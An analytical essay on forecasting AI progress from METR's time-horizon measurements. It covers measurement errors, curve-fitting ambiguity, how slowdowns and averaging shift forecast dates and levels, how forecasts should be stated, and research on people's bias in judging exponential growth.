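The way a chart handles METR's warning about horizons above 16 hours can also mislead readers. If someone records every model above that level as "16 hours", the chart flattens even though the models keep improving. Leaving those models out creates a gap that is just as easy to misread. For example, METR's page has no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, and METR warns readers not to treat the page as a complete record of the most capable models.

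The AI critic Gary Marcus objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the suite has run out of tasks only at 50% success, with plenty of room left at 80% and even more at 95%. He is right that stricter thresholds keep the horizon within the range of the tasks, which makes them useful for detecting a slowdown. But for recent models, other reasonable ways of fitting the curve can as much as double the 80% horizon, and METR says that measuring a 99% horizon accurately would take many more very short tasks.

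Until March 2026, a statistical mistake made growth in METR's data look too fast. METR's method included a penalty that flattened each model's success curve, which tended to lower the 50% horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones. METR reports that fixing the mistake cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

Errors in the human times have a similar effect. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of expert guesses within a factor of 4. The tasks that look longest are therefore likely to be ones whose length METR has overestimated, which matters only for the strongest models. METR estimated the effect by adding noise to the task lengths, measuring how much the horizons rose, and extrapolating back to zero noise. This lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, but made little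 difference for models before Opus 4.5. METR considers the correction very uncertain.

Errors in the estimates for the newest models distort the measured curvature most, because the ends of a series have the most influence on it. In the example with 15 models, overestimating the last one by one doubling raises c by about 0.18, which would hide almost three quarters of a slowdown that had halved the growth rate. Underestimating it by one doubling would lower c by the same amount, so steady growth would appear to be slowing.

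Changing the tasks can also change the measured trend. When METR re-evaluated the same models on its larger task suite in January 2026, its estimates went down for older models and up for newer ones, which shortened the estimated doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89.

Plotting only record-holders can make progress look slower or faster than it is. A record never falls, so an overestimate stays at the top until a better model passes it. If horizons double every four months and one estimate is a full doubling too high, steady progress will bring no new record for about four months, which looks like a plateau. Testing more models looks like progress, because the best of ten noisy results is usually higher than the best of two. With a scatter of 0.7 doublings, going from two equally good models to ten raises the expected record by about 60%.

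People also read too much into single models. When METR published GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes in August 2025, one commenter on tdo's post called it strong evidence against the super-exponential curve in *AI 2027*, which reached 4 hours by the end of that year. METR later estimated 4 hours for Mythos Preview, which it added to its chart in May 2026, so the curve was early by only months.

Choosing a break date after looking at the data makes false alarms more likely. If someone tests ten possible dates and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 40% when the tests are independent. Neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the real figure is lower, but still well above 5%. A test can also miss a real break. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a benchmark of machine-learning skills, but had only about a year of data from before reasoning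 models and warned that its analysis had limited statistical power.

### How well the doubling time survives reanalysis

METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known. The reanalysis by ErnestScribbler, published in November 2026, allowed for uncertainty in those times and found that horizons could change by a factor of 2.3 while the doubling time changed by less than 10%. Confidence intervals for the horizons also became 14% wider, and accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%.

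An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor changes neither the slope nor the curvature of the line on a logarithmic chart, so it can't create or hide a slowdown.

An error that changes with task length is more serious. For example, if METR had timed faster people only on tasks longer than a few hours, growth would appear to slow as models reached those tasks.

Nguyen and Fithian point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that new, longer tasks could include another stretch like the one between 2 and 30 minutes, where difficulty for AI hardly changes. Horizons would then rise unusually fast through that stretch. If difficulty instead rose unusually steeply over some range, horizons would seem to stall there even if the models kept improving at the same pace. METR's standard method wouldn't reveal either problem because it assumes a constant relationship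 between task length and difficulty.

Running each model more times on the same tasks wouldn't help much, but adding tasks would help more. If repeated attempts were independent, we would expect models to always succeed or always fail on about 60% of tasks. The real figure is 83%, so a second attempt at the same task often adds little information.

### Can the data tell one curve from another?

Comparing curves works well when their shapes are very different. For models released between early 2019 and March 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which rises to infinity by a finite date. Horizons had grown from seconds to about an hour, which a straight line on an ordinary chart can't fit.

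It is much harder to tell a steady exponential from one that is gently speeding up or slowing down. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* used METR's results for models up to GPT-5.2 to estimate every model's ability and every task's difficulty together. It modelled ability over time as a straight line, a quadratic, a power law or an S-curve. All four fitted about equally well but gave very different forecasts at 50% success.

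| Path of ability over time | Horizon reaches one month | Horizon reaches 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line (exponential horizon) | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| S-curve | Almost never | Almost never |

The power law could have bent either way, and it fitted the data better with an upward bend, meaning faster-than-exponential growth. The S-curve fitted equally well, because it can bend upwards through the existing data and level off afterwards. The upward bend therefore doesn't rule out a later slowdown.

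A METR researcher commented that adding older models would narrow the choice, and expected the straight line and a slightly upward-bending power law to fit best over the whole period since 2019. But when the author added the older models, the four fits remained close. Those models also introduced a well-known kink, which no single smooth curve follows well.

Some quantities are even more sensitive than the shape of the trend. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* compared AI with human success rates instead of using a fixed 50%, which produced the horizon in its title, more than 800,000 years. In a later comment, the author agreed that such horizons depend heavily on the human baseline. A stronger baseline changed the estimated date of human-level performance much less, from early to late 2026.

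The four-curve comparison also tested a formula with a finite-time singularity. The fit started from an assumed range of dates for the singularity and used the data to adjust it. The estimated date hardly moved from that assumption.

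## What does a possible slowdown do to forecast dates and their uncertainty?

Suppose the best AI systems have a time horizon of 40 hours, and it doubles every 3.6 months. The doubling time is METR's latest estimate, from Kinniment and colleagues. The 40-hour starting level is a rougher estimate. According to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Benjamin Todd used scores on Anthropic's capability index to estimate that the most powerful available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. When would such systems manage a task that takes a person a month or a year of work?

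A working year is about 2,000 hours, so a working month is about 167 hours. Going from 40 hours to 167 takes log₂(167/40) = 2.06 doublings, and going from 40 to 2,000 takes 5.64. The table gives the waiting time in months for five scenarios, all starting from the same level and the same growth rate. The last column is for ten years of work, which is 8.97 doublings away.

| What happens to the doubling time | Work-month | Work-year | Ten work-years |
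|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 7.0 | 16 | 22 |
| It stays at 3.6 months | 7.4 | 20 | 32 |
| Each doubling takes 10% more time than the last | 7.8 | 26 | 49 |
| It stays at 3.6 months for a year, then becomes 7 | 7.4 | 28 | 51 |
| The growth rate halves every year | 9.7 | Never | Never |

If we count from December 2026, the horizon reaches a work-month between July and September 2027 in every row. It could reach a work-year in April 2028, in April 2029 or never, depending on the row. In the last row, growth stops after 4.8 doublings, so the horizon never passes about 1,120 hours.

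If each doubling takes 10% more or less time than the one before, the second differs from the first by only 11 days. But if doublings are getting longer, the sixth takes 5.8 months. The forecast dates in the first and third rows therefore differ by less than a month for the work-month, but by more than two years for ten work-years.

A near date still depends on the current growth rate, so an abrupt change can move it. If the doubling time jumped to seven months immediately, AI would reach work-month tasks in 14 months. That would still be early compared with older forecasts. Infobae's *La revolución de los modelos de lenguaje pone a prueba los límites* (2025) reported that AI would manage 167-hour tasks by 2030 on METR's original seven-month trend.

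A forecast date can depend as much on how the target is defined as on the growth curve. In early 2026, when the longest measured horizon was 12 hours, Fox expected in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that AI would manage a week-long task in 2028, a month-long task in 2029 and a year-long task in 2031. Those dates fit a seven-month doubling time if every hour counts, so that a week is 168 hours and a year is 8,760. Counting only working hours would make each date about 15 months earlier.

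### Why levels are more uncertain than dates

If a target is n doublings away and the doubling time d stays constant, it arrives after

T = n · d

so an error of 10% in the doubling time is an error of 10% in the waiting time. The level at a fixed date t is

x(t) = x₀ · 2^(t/d)

and here the doubling time sits in the exponent. In the example, changing d by 10% moves the work-year by two months either way. After three years, though, the horizon could have grown 545-fold or 2,200-fold, instead of the central 1,024-fold.

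The five futures in the first table show the same thing. This table gives their horizons in hours.

| What happens to the doubling time | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 580 | 55,000 |
| It stays at 3.6 months | 400 | 4,100 |
| Each doubling takes 10% more time than the last | 320 | 1,600 |
| It stays at 3.6 months for a year, then becomes 7 | 400 | 1,300 |
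| The growth rate halves every year | 210 | 490 |

On four of the five curves, AI will manage a work-year in 16 to 28 months, and on the fifth it never will. The same five curves differ by a factor of more than 100 in what AI will manage in two years.

Suppose a forecaster thinks that doubling times of 3 and 6 months are equally likely, and that whichever is right will stay constant. AI would then reach work-year tasks in either 17 or 34 months, which averages to about 25 months. Using the average doubling time, 4.5 months, gives the same date, because the wait is proportional to the doubling time.

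No such shortcut works for levels. After three years, the horizon has grown either 64-fold or 4,096-fold, and the mean of the two is 2,080-fold. Growth would be only 256-fold at the average doubling time of 4.5 months, and 512-fold at the average growth rate of 3 doublings a year, which is still about a quarter of the mean. Both results are too low because 98% of the mean comes from the fast scenario, and averaging first replaces that scenario with a slower one.

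The mean also doesn't match either scenario. Starting from 40 hours, the two scenarios give about 15 months and 80 years of human work, and their mean is more than 40 years.

### Weitzman's argument about averages

Economists met this problem when valuing the distant future. Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, considered someone who must decide today whether to pay for a benefit centuries away without knowing future interest rates. He proposed averaging the discount factors rather than the rates. A discount factor is what a future dollar is worth today at a given rate.

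*Harnessing uncertainty*, from Shaping Tomorrow's World, gives an example from the economist Kenneth Arrow and colleagues. $1,000 due in 50 years is worth $606.53 today at a discount rate of 1%, but only $30.20 at 7%. If the two rates are equally likely, the average value is about $318, which corresponds to a single rate of 2.3%. Discounting at the average of the two rates, 4%, would give only $135. At longer horizons, the 7% scenario adds almost nothing to the average value, and the effective rate falls towards 1%.

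With growth in place of discounting, the sign changes and the fastest scenario takes over. Let scenario j have probability pⱼ and a constant relative growth rate gⱼ. The mean level is proportional to the sum of pⱼ · e^(gⱼt), and its own growth rate is

G(t) = Σ wⱼ(t) · gⱼ

where the weight wⱼ(t) is scenario j's share of the mean at time t. Fast scenarios gain share as they pull ahead, so G rises. Differentiating gives the speed at which it rises:

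G′(t) = Σ wⱼ(t) · (gⱼ − G(t))²

This is the weighted variance of the growth rates, which is positive as long as the rates differ between scenarios. Weitzman derived the same equation, with a minus sign, for his discount rate.

With doubling times of 3 and 6 months, the two scenarios grow at 4 and 2 doublings a year. Their mean initially grows at 3 doublings a year, rising to 3.6 after one year and 3.97 after three. The mean therefore curves upwards on a logarithmic chart, although growth does not accelerate in either scenario.

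With only two scenarios, the mean's growth rate levels off at 4 doublings a year, so the mean isn't strictly super-exponential. It would be if there were no fastest scenario. Suppose the possible growth rates follow a bell curve with the same mean and spread, 3 doublings a year with a standard deviation of 1. The mean's growth rate then rises by 0.69 doublings a year, every year, without limit. After three years, the mean level is about 4,450 times its starting value. After ten years, it is growing at almost 10 doublings a year, which is about seven standard deviations above the centre of the forecaster's bell curve.

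The effect depends on the rates persisting. Newell and Pizer (2003), in *Discounting the distant future*, used two centuries of American interest rates to compare a model in which the rate wanders with one in which it keeps returning to an average. They found that the distant future should be discounted at a much lower rate when uncertain rates are highly correlated over time, so that a high or low rate tends to last. In the AI example, suppose a coin toss decided every year whether growth would be 2 or 4 doublings. Fast and slow years would partly cancel, and the mean would multiply by (4 + 16)/2 = 10 each year, which is ordinary exponential growth. It would reach 1,000-fold after three years, compared with 2,080-fold if a single toss set the rate for all three.

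A forecaster could also reverse Weitzman's argument and average today's horizon as a fraction of the future one, instead of averaging how many times longer the future horizon is. After three years, today's horizon is either 1/64 or 1/4,096 of the new one. The mean of those fractions is 1/126, which implies 126-fold growth and gives most of the weight to the slow scenario. Economists call the equivalent conflict over discount rates the Weitzman–Gollier puzzle. *How Should the Distant Future be Discounted When Discount Rates are Uncertain?* (Gollier and Weitzman, 2010) showed that the two approaches agree once people plan their spending optimally and adjust the probabilities for risk, and that the long-run rate does fall towards its lowest possible value. That settles the matter for money, where economists have a definite question to answer about what a future payment is worth, but nobody has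 a comparable reason to prefer one way of averaging time horizons.

### Why medians behave better

Medians avoid the conflict because they depend only on the order of the scenarios. If the median growth rate is 3 doublings a year and every scenario has a constant rate, then the median doubling time is 4 months, the median growth over three years is 512-fold and the median date for reaching the work-year is 22.6 months away. A forecaster can convert any of these medians directly into the others.

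Even if the growth rate changes, the median date for reaching a work-year is still the date when the median horizon reaches 2,000 hours, provided the horizon never falls. With equal weight on the five scenarios in the tables, the median horizon after two years is 1,600 hours, and the median date for the work-year is just under 26 months away. The mean horizon after two years is about 12,500 hours, three times the horizon in the second-fastest scenario.

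A small chance of an extreme outcome can also make a mean infinite while barely changing the median. In the future where each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the formula gives an infinite horizon after 36 months. Someone who gives that curve even a 1% chance, and takes the formula literally, has an infinite mean horizon from then on. Similarly, a 1% chance of a ceiling below 2,000 hours makes the mean date for reaching the work-year infinite.

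That stability is a problem for anyone planning around the forecast, because the rare fast case may matter most. *Quickly, There's No Time* warns against plans that assume they have until after 2027, and against plans that assume the crucial events happen in 2027 and have no fallback if they come later. A median alone doesn't show how early or late those events could come, so a forecast also needs an early and a late percentile.

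### An error in the starting level becomes a delay

If the true starting level is lower than the forecaster thinks by a factor f, the system has log₂ f more doublings to complete, and at a constant doubling time d it arrives late by

delay = d · log₂ f

Starting from a horizon of 20 hours instead of 40 adds one doubling, or 3.6 months, to a forecast. ErnestScribbler found that systematic errors could move METR's horizons by a factor of 2.3, which would shift the forecast date by 4.3 months, or by 8.4 months at the old doubling time of seven months.

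A gap between models on an index can be converted to time in the same way, by dividing it by the number of points gained per year. In a note on METR's data from Anthropic, dprkay (2026, *dprkay's Shortform*) compared unreleased models with public ones that had the same dates and found gaps of 1.6 to 1.7 index points. Those gaps equal about three weeks of progress at 29 points a year, or about six weeks at half that pace.

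Some level errors are much larger. Redwood Research had expected horizons on easily checked software tasks to be about 4 times as long as on METR's suite, but they turned out to be about 20 times as long. That error is 2.3 doublings, or about eight months at the current pace, and it points to AI arriving earlier than forecast. Ramez Naam's comparison suggests an error in the opposite direction, with a 33-fold gap, or about 5 doublings, between benchmark-based estimates and OpenAI's real research tasks.

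How long a gap of five doublings takes to close depends on how fast the horizon on real work is growing. If it doubles every 3.6 months, as the benchmark horizon does, real work is 18 months behind the benchmark. But the rough estimate of its doubling time from OpenAI's own success rates was 19 months, at 80% success, and five doublings at that pace take eight years. The 19-month figure is a long extrapolation from a few months of data, so the eight years shouldn't be taken as a forecast.

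If growth is slowing, the extra doubling comes at the end, when doublings take longest. The next table shows the delay in months when the true starting level is 20 hours but the forecaster has assumed 40. The initial doubling time is 3.6 months in every row.

| What happens to the doubling time | Delay to the work-month | Delay to the work-year |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 2.9 | 2.0 |
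| It stays at 3.6 months | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Each doubling takes 10% more time than the last | 4.4 | 6.2 |
| The growth rate halves every year | 7.8 | Never reached |

If growth has a ceiling, a modest error in the starting level can determine whether the target is reachable. In the last row, the horizon can grow only 28-fold, so it never reaches 2,000 hours if it starts at 40, but does after almost five years if it starts at 80.

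Fox advised policymakers to watch the slope of METR's chart more than the current point on it, since it hardly matters whether the best horizon is 12 hours or 16. That difference is 0.4 doublings, or six weeks at the current pace, so the advice is right for distant targets but can mislead for near ones. If the level is uncertain by a factor of 2 and the doubling time by 10%, the level matters more than the doubling time for any target less than ten doublings away, which includes both the work-month and the work-year. However, a future change in the growth rate can be far larger than 10%, and that would overturn this comparison.

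A temporary speed-up or slowdown leaves the level permanently higher or lower than it would have been. *METR Time Horizons* considers the possibility that the fast growth of 2024 and 2025 was an aberration and doubling times return to seven months. Two years of doubling every 3.5 months would still leave horizons about ten times longer than without the speed-up, a two-year lead at the slower rate. Similarly, if the doubling time in the worked example rose to seven months for one year and then returned to 3.6, the horizon would be 1.6 doublings behind, and every later target would be reached almost six months late.

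### Ajeya Cotra's forecast for 2026

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast the longest time horizon METR would report by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, and extending the long-run trend of a little less than two doublings a year from there gave somewhat less than 20 hours. Cotra's median forecast was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40 hours.

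In doublings, this range is nearly symmetrical, with about 0.7 on each side of the median. Reaching 24 hours in the 13 months from the release of Opus 4.5 to the end of 2026 requires a doubling time of 5.7 months, and reaching 40 hours requires 4.3 months, so Cotra was taking both growth rates seriously. Two weeks after Cotra's forecast, METR published its faster estimate of about four months. Over the same 13 months, that rate would have given 47 hours, which is above Cotra's 80th percentile.

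The forecast looked out of date by 20 February, when METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. The median forecast was for 2.3 doublings over the whole period, and 1.3 of them had apparently happened between two models released two and a half months apart. The estimate was very noisy, but Cotra had a second reason to revise the forecast. METR's suite had 19 software tasks that it estimated would take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. On 5 March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year, if METR could measure it.

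Raising the forecast from 24 hours to 100 adds about two doublings. If Cotra had kept the implied doubling time of 5.7 months and only updated the starting level to 12 hours in February, the forecast would have risen to about 45 hours, which accounts for 0.9 doublings. The other 1.1 came from a faster rate, since going from 12 hours to 100 by December takes a doubling time of about 3.6 months. A single noisy measurement therefore raised the forecast twice, once as a higher starting point and again as evidence of a steeper trend, and if that measurement was too high, both increases were too large.

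The next record came in May, when Claude Mythos Preview reached roughly 16 hours, the limit of what METR's suite could measure. If Todd's later estimate of 30 to 40 hours is about right, Cotra's original median was too low and the March revision was too high, but the original 80th percentile was close. On an exponential trend, a forecast that is wrong by a factor of 1.5 to 3 after a year is off by only two to six months.

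### How to state a forecast

A forecaster can make most of these assumptions clear by stating the curve, the current rate, how that rate may change, and the date after which they no longer trust the trend. A forecast like "AI will do a year's work by August 2028" leaves out all four.

A forecast should specify what its curve measures, such as the time horizon on well-defined software tasks at 50% success. It should give the growth rate as a range and specify the period it covers, because "doubling every 3.6 months" and "doubling every seven months" can both be fair summaries of METR's record over different years. It should also give a range for the starting level, since a factor of 2 there shifts the forecast date by one doubling time.

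Possible changes in the rate are the hardest part to describe clearly. "Slowing by 10%" could mean per doubling or per year, which lead to different long-run curves. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) is clearer. It states that if events keep moving at about 65% of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario, AI will automate coding in 2028. Readers can redo that calculation with another percentage. At 65%, an event that the scenario placed two years after its publication in April 2025 would take 37 months and arrive in May 2028. At 50%, it would take four years. By contrast, Mother Jones quotes Cotra in November 2026 as saying that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. The word "naively" signals an extrapolation, but a reader can't tell which one.

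The last element, an end date, guards against what Marcus calls the trillion pound baby fallacy. An eight-pound baby that kept doubling its weight every five months, as babies roughly do at first, would weigh a trillion pounds at age 15. Marcus was objecting to a forecast that Anthropic would have $2 trillion in revenue in 2030. Everyone knows roughly when babies stop doubling their weight, but an AI forecaster has to name a date when the doubling will stop and give a reason for it, such as when spending on chips can no longer keep up.

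A trend can also stop being meaningful because of what it measures. Cotra doubts that the time horizon is still a sensible measure for tasks of several weeks, because people can split long projects into shorter pieces. Many software projects that take months are bundles of tasks lasting a few weeks each. At the extreme, AI agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks could make steady progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing and others carrying out the pieces. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. A colleague at METR has proposed measuring tasks by how long a large team would need instead. If either idea is right, AI could go from month-long to year-long projects quickly, whatever happens to the doubling time.

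Early checks make a forecast easier to correct. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* criticizes Anthropic's prediction partly for being imprecise and for lacking intermediate predictions that could be proved wrong sooner. But a check is useful only if it comes late enough for the steady-growth and slowdown forecasts to differ clearly. In the worked example, steady growth gives a horizon of 400 hours after a year, while a growth rate that halves every year gives 210 hours, a difference that a factor-of-2 measurement error could hide. After 18 months, the horizons are 1,280 and 345 hours.

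A full forecast for the worked example might read: "The 50% horizon on well-defined software tasks is between 20 and 80 hours in December 2026 and doubles every 3.2 to 4 months. I expect the growth rate to hold until the end of 2027, because METR found no bottleneck likely to slow progress much within a year. I therefore expect the horizon to reach a work-month in July 2027, give or take four months. I don't trust the growth rate to hold long enough to give a single date for a work-year. The horizon reaches it in August 2028 if growth stays constant and in early 2029 if each doubling takes 10% longer than the one before, and I give a 15% chance that it never does. If the horizon is below 600 hours in June 2028, I will drop the constant-growth curve."

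## Do people forecast better from growth rates or from doubling times?

A time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows by about 900% a year. These two descriptions are mathematically equivalent, but people forecast differently depending on which one they are given. They project steady growth much better from a doubling time than from a percentage, although most still underestimate how large a fast-growing quantity will get. Doubling times help less when people have to judge a change in the growth rate, and may even mislead them.

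### How badly people misjudge compounding

Psychologists call the tendency to underestimate exponential growth "exponential growth bias". In 1975, Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people the first years of a pollution series that grew by a factor of e, about 2.7, every year, and asked for its value in the tenth year. Continuing the exponential gives e¹⁰, or about 22,000, but 90% of the participants gave less than half that.

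*Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* sums up those results in a formula. If a series grows by a factor of e^b at each step, people extend it by a factor of roughly e^(βb), with β usually below 0.2. At β = 0.2, someone who sees growth of 172% a year continues it at 22% a year, so their implied doubling time is five times too long. Seeing more of the series doesn't improve people's extrapolations.

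Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, called the 1975 study "seriously flawed" and noted that researchers cite it more and more. In any task of this kind, the start of a curve doesn't determine the rest, so someone who expects pollution to level off could give a low answer without making an arithmetic mistake.

Questions about the past avoid that problem. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, participants guessed the total number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days in March 2020. On average, their guesses rose in almost a straight line. They were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and they understated the growth over the period by 45.7%.

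### One outbreak described in two ways

Another solution is to tell people the growth rate. Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, did this in an online experiment with 459 students at Swiss universities, many of them in law, medicine or architecture. The experiment ran on 25 and 26 March 2020, when the pandemic had closed the country's schools and most of its shops.

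Every student read about a country with 974 cases of a disease. Half read that cases were growing by 26% a day, and that measures such as social distancing would cut this to 9%. The other half read that cases were doubling every 3 days, and would double every 8 days with the measures. The growth was the same in both versions, apart from rounding. Within each half, some students estimated the number of cases after 30 days, and others estimated how long it would take to reach a million. Schonger and Sele asked all the students not to use calculators.

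The table gives the median answers. The percentages in brackets show how many students underestimated the growth or, in the third and sixth rows, the benefit of slowing it.

| Question | Correct answer | Given growth rates | Given doubling times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases after 30 days, slow growth | 13,000 | 5,000 (65%) | 15,000 (41%) |
| Cases after 30 days, fast growth | 1 million | 15,000 (90%) | 256,000 (67%) |
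| Cases avoided by slowing growth | 985,000 | 8,600 (94%) | 82,000 (87%) |
| Days to a million, slow growth | 80 | 90 (54%) | 80 (28%) |
| Days to a million, fast growth | 30 | 30 (42%) | 30 (21%) |
| Days gained by slowing growth | 50 | 60 (44%) | 50 (36%) |

For fast growth, the median answer was 67 times too low when people were given growth rates and 4 times too low when they were given doubling times. The first answer, 15,000 cases after 30 days, implies that cases doubled about every 7.6 days, and the second, 256,000 cases, implies that they doubled about every 3.7 days. The true doubling time was 3 days.

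Rounding 974 up to 1,000 and doubling it eight times also gives 256,000, but the correct number of doublings is ten. A doubling time may help because it gives people something to count, even if they lose count or stop early.

The median answers were much more accurate when the question was about time. Part of the reason is arithmetic, since an answer that is two doublings short is four times too low in cases but only six days out of 30 off in time. But that can't be the whole explanation, because fewer people underestimated growth at all. Among those given doubling times for the fast outbreak, the share who did so fell from 67% to 21%.

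Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, returned to the students who had estimated cases. They note that researchers disagree about how people underestimate growth. One model assumes that people continue the curve as a slower exponential, while another treats their guess as a weighted average of the exponential answer and a straight line. Straight-line growth, which adds 26% of the original 974 cases every day, gives about 8,600 cases after 30 days, and compounding gives a million. The students' median answer of 15,000 was far closer to the straight-line result.

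The students showed the bias even though most of them knew about it. When Schonger and Sele asked how others had probably answered the question about fast growth, 83% of those given growth rates and 91% of those given doubling times said most people's answers were too low.

The question about slowing the outbreak is the closest to a forecast about slowing AI progress, and people did worst on it. The median answer was still better with doubling times, but it was 12 times too low. Many students also expected a smaller benefit than their own forecasts implied. Among those who saw this question first, a regression put the answer at 37% of the difference between their two separate forecasts in the growth-rate group and 14% in the doubling-time group. So students given doubling times forecast better at each rate, but used less of that understanding when judging the change from one rate to the other.

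### The miles-per-gallon effect

Doubling times could cause a separate mistake, which Richard Larrick and Jack Soll of Duke University found in a 2008 study of cars. They asked 77 college students to rank five car replacements by how much fuel each would save over 10,000 miles. Going from 18 to 28 miles per gallon saves 198 gallons and going from 34 to 50 saves 94, but on average the students ranked the second replacement higher. Sixty percent of the students ranked the replacements by the increase in miles per gallon, and 1% ranked them by the fuel saved.

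Larrick and Soll then asked 171 adults whether a town should replace 100 cars that got 15 miles per gallon with cars that got 19, or 100 cars that got 34 with cars that got 44. The first option saves more than twice as much fuel as the second. Only 25% of people chose it when they saw miles per gallon alone, but 64% did when they also saw gallons per 100 miles.

The mistake is to assume that equal changes in a ratio have equal effects. Fuel use over a fixed distance is inversely proportional to miles per gallon, just as the number of doublings in a fixed period is inversely proportional to the doubling time. If a doubling time falls from 8 months to 7, growth rises from 1.5 doublings a year to 1.71, a gain of about 0.2. If it falls from 4 months to 3, growth rises from 3 doublings a year to 4, a gain of 1. Each change is one month, but after three years the first makes the quantity about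 1.6 times as large as it would otherwise have been, and the second makes it 8 times as large.

The better unit depends on the question. Macmillan Learning's *Framing Fuel Efficiency* points out that miles per gallon is the right unit for working out whether a car will get home before it needs fuel, but gallons per mile is right for choosing a car. American fuel-economy labels now carry both.

Similarly, doublings per year could mislead people about when growth will reach a target, because equal increases don't bring the date forward equally. If the target is ten doublings away, going from 1 doubling a year to 2 brings it five years closer, but going from 3 to 4 brings it only ten months closer. Equal cuts in the doubling time do have equal effects. For the same target, a cut from 8 months to 7 brings the date ten months closer, and so does a cut from 4 to 3.

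It therefore makes sense to use doubling times when forecasting a date, and doublings per year when forecasting how large something will be on a given date or when comparing two periods of growth. Schonger and Sele's results directly support the first recommendation, because their students did best when they were given doubling times and asked about time. The second is an inference from the miles-per-gallon effect in cars. Schonger and Sele didn't test doublings per year, since they described growth rates as daily percentages, and they asked about only one change of rate. In that case students did better with doubling times than with percentages, so the miles-per-gallon effect is no reason to go back to percentages.

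Schonger and Sele recommend that people who have only a percentage growth rate divide 72 by it to estimate the doubling time. For growth of 26% a day, this gives 2.8 days, close to the true 3. But like dividing 70 by the percentage, it fails for the large year-over-year percentages that people quote for AI.

Showing the reciprocal of a growing quantity can also help. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* reports that people made much smaller errors when they saw a decreasing series instead of a growing one. For example, population growth could be shown as a decline in land per person. When the decreasing series was presented as numbers rather than a graph, about a quarter of the participants extrapolated correctly.

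Doubling times are also an awkward way to describe growth that is coming to an end. *On COVID-19 Modelling* notes that doubling an epidemic's doubling time halves its growth rate, but a government can do this any number of times without bringing the growth rate to zero. Zero growth corresponds to an infinite doubling time, so it can be plotted on a chart of growth rates but not on a chart of doubling times.

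### Do logarithmic charts help?

A logarithmic chart seems like a good way to avoid the bias, because it turns exponential growth into a straight line, which people are good at extending. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) tested 521 people on scatterplots and found that they extrapolated linear trends precisely and with little bias.

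Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, tested the idea on curves whose growth rate was falling. They recruited 122 volunteers through social media and explained the two kinds of scale. Each volunteer saw 20 charts, each showing the first 20 days of an imaginary outbreak, and estimated the number of cases on day 30. Cases doubled in a day at first, and by day 30 they were growing at between 22% and 29% a day.

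For the slowest outbreak, which grew by an average of 31% a day, people's estimates were close to correct with logarithmic charts and too low with ordinary ones. Logarithmic charts also gave better estimates when growth averaged 34% a day. For the three faster outbreaks, people underestimated growth on both kinds of chart, and logarithmic charts were clearly better only than an ordinary chart whose axis ran up to 10,000 cases, far above the data. The range of the axis made no difference on logarithmic charts.

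These results don't show that people can spot a slowdown on a logarithmic chart. The line was bending downwards, so extending it straight would have given too high a forecast. But people tend to guess too low, so the two errors may have partly cancelled. Hutzler and colleagues expected the falling growth rate to make the task easier, for much the same reason. With a steady exponential, the same volunteers might have guessed too low on the logarithmic charts as well.

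*The exponential growth bias in graphs* also warns that either a linear or a logarithmic scale can strongly distort people's interpretation when it doesn't suit the context. For a chart like METR's, a logarithmic scale is better for seeing whether the growth rate has changed. Readers who want to know what the next few years would bring still have to convert a height on the chart into hours, and labeling a point or two with the number of hours would probably help them.

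### Do these results apply to AI forecasters?

Most participants in these experiments were students or members of the public who answered by intuition. AI forecasters may make the same errors even though they understand exponentials and have spreadsheets. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, a protocol for a review of the research, says that the bias occurs even among people with an advanced education in mathematics. Having tools also doesn't guarantee that people use them where they matter. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, Cordes, Foltice and Langer (2019) found that the amount people would pay for help with the arithmetic had little to do with how much it would help them.

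Experts have underestimated AI progress. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes forecasting contests run by the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt, in which forecasters predicted scores on benchmarks such as MATH and MMLU. Progress was faster than they expected in 2021 and again in the follow-up contest for 2023, and experts in the field had predicted even less progress than the forecasters. But benchmark scores tend to follow S-shaped curves, so someone can underestimate them without misjudging any compounding. Experts also sometimes overestimate progress. Ajeya Cotra's January forecast of the time horizon for the end of 2026 was probably too low, and her March forecast was probably too high.

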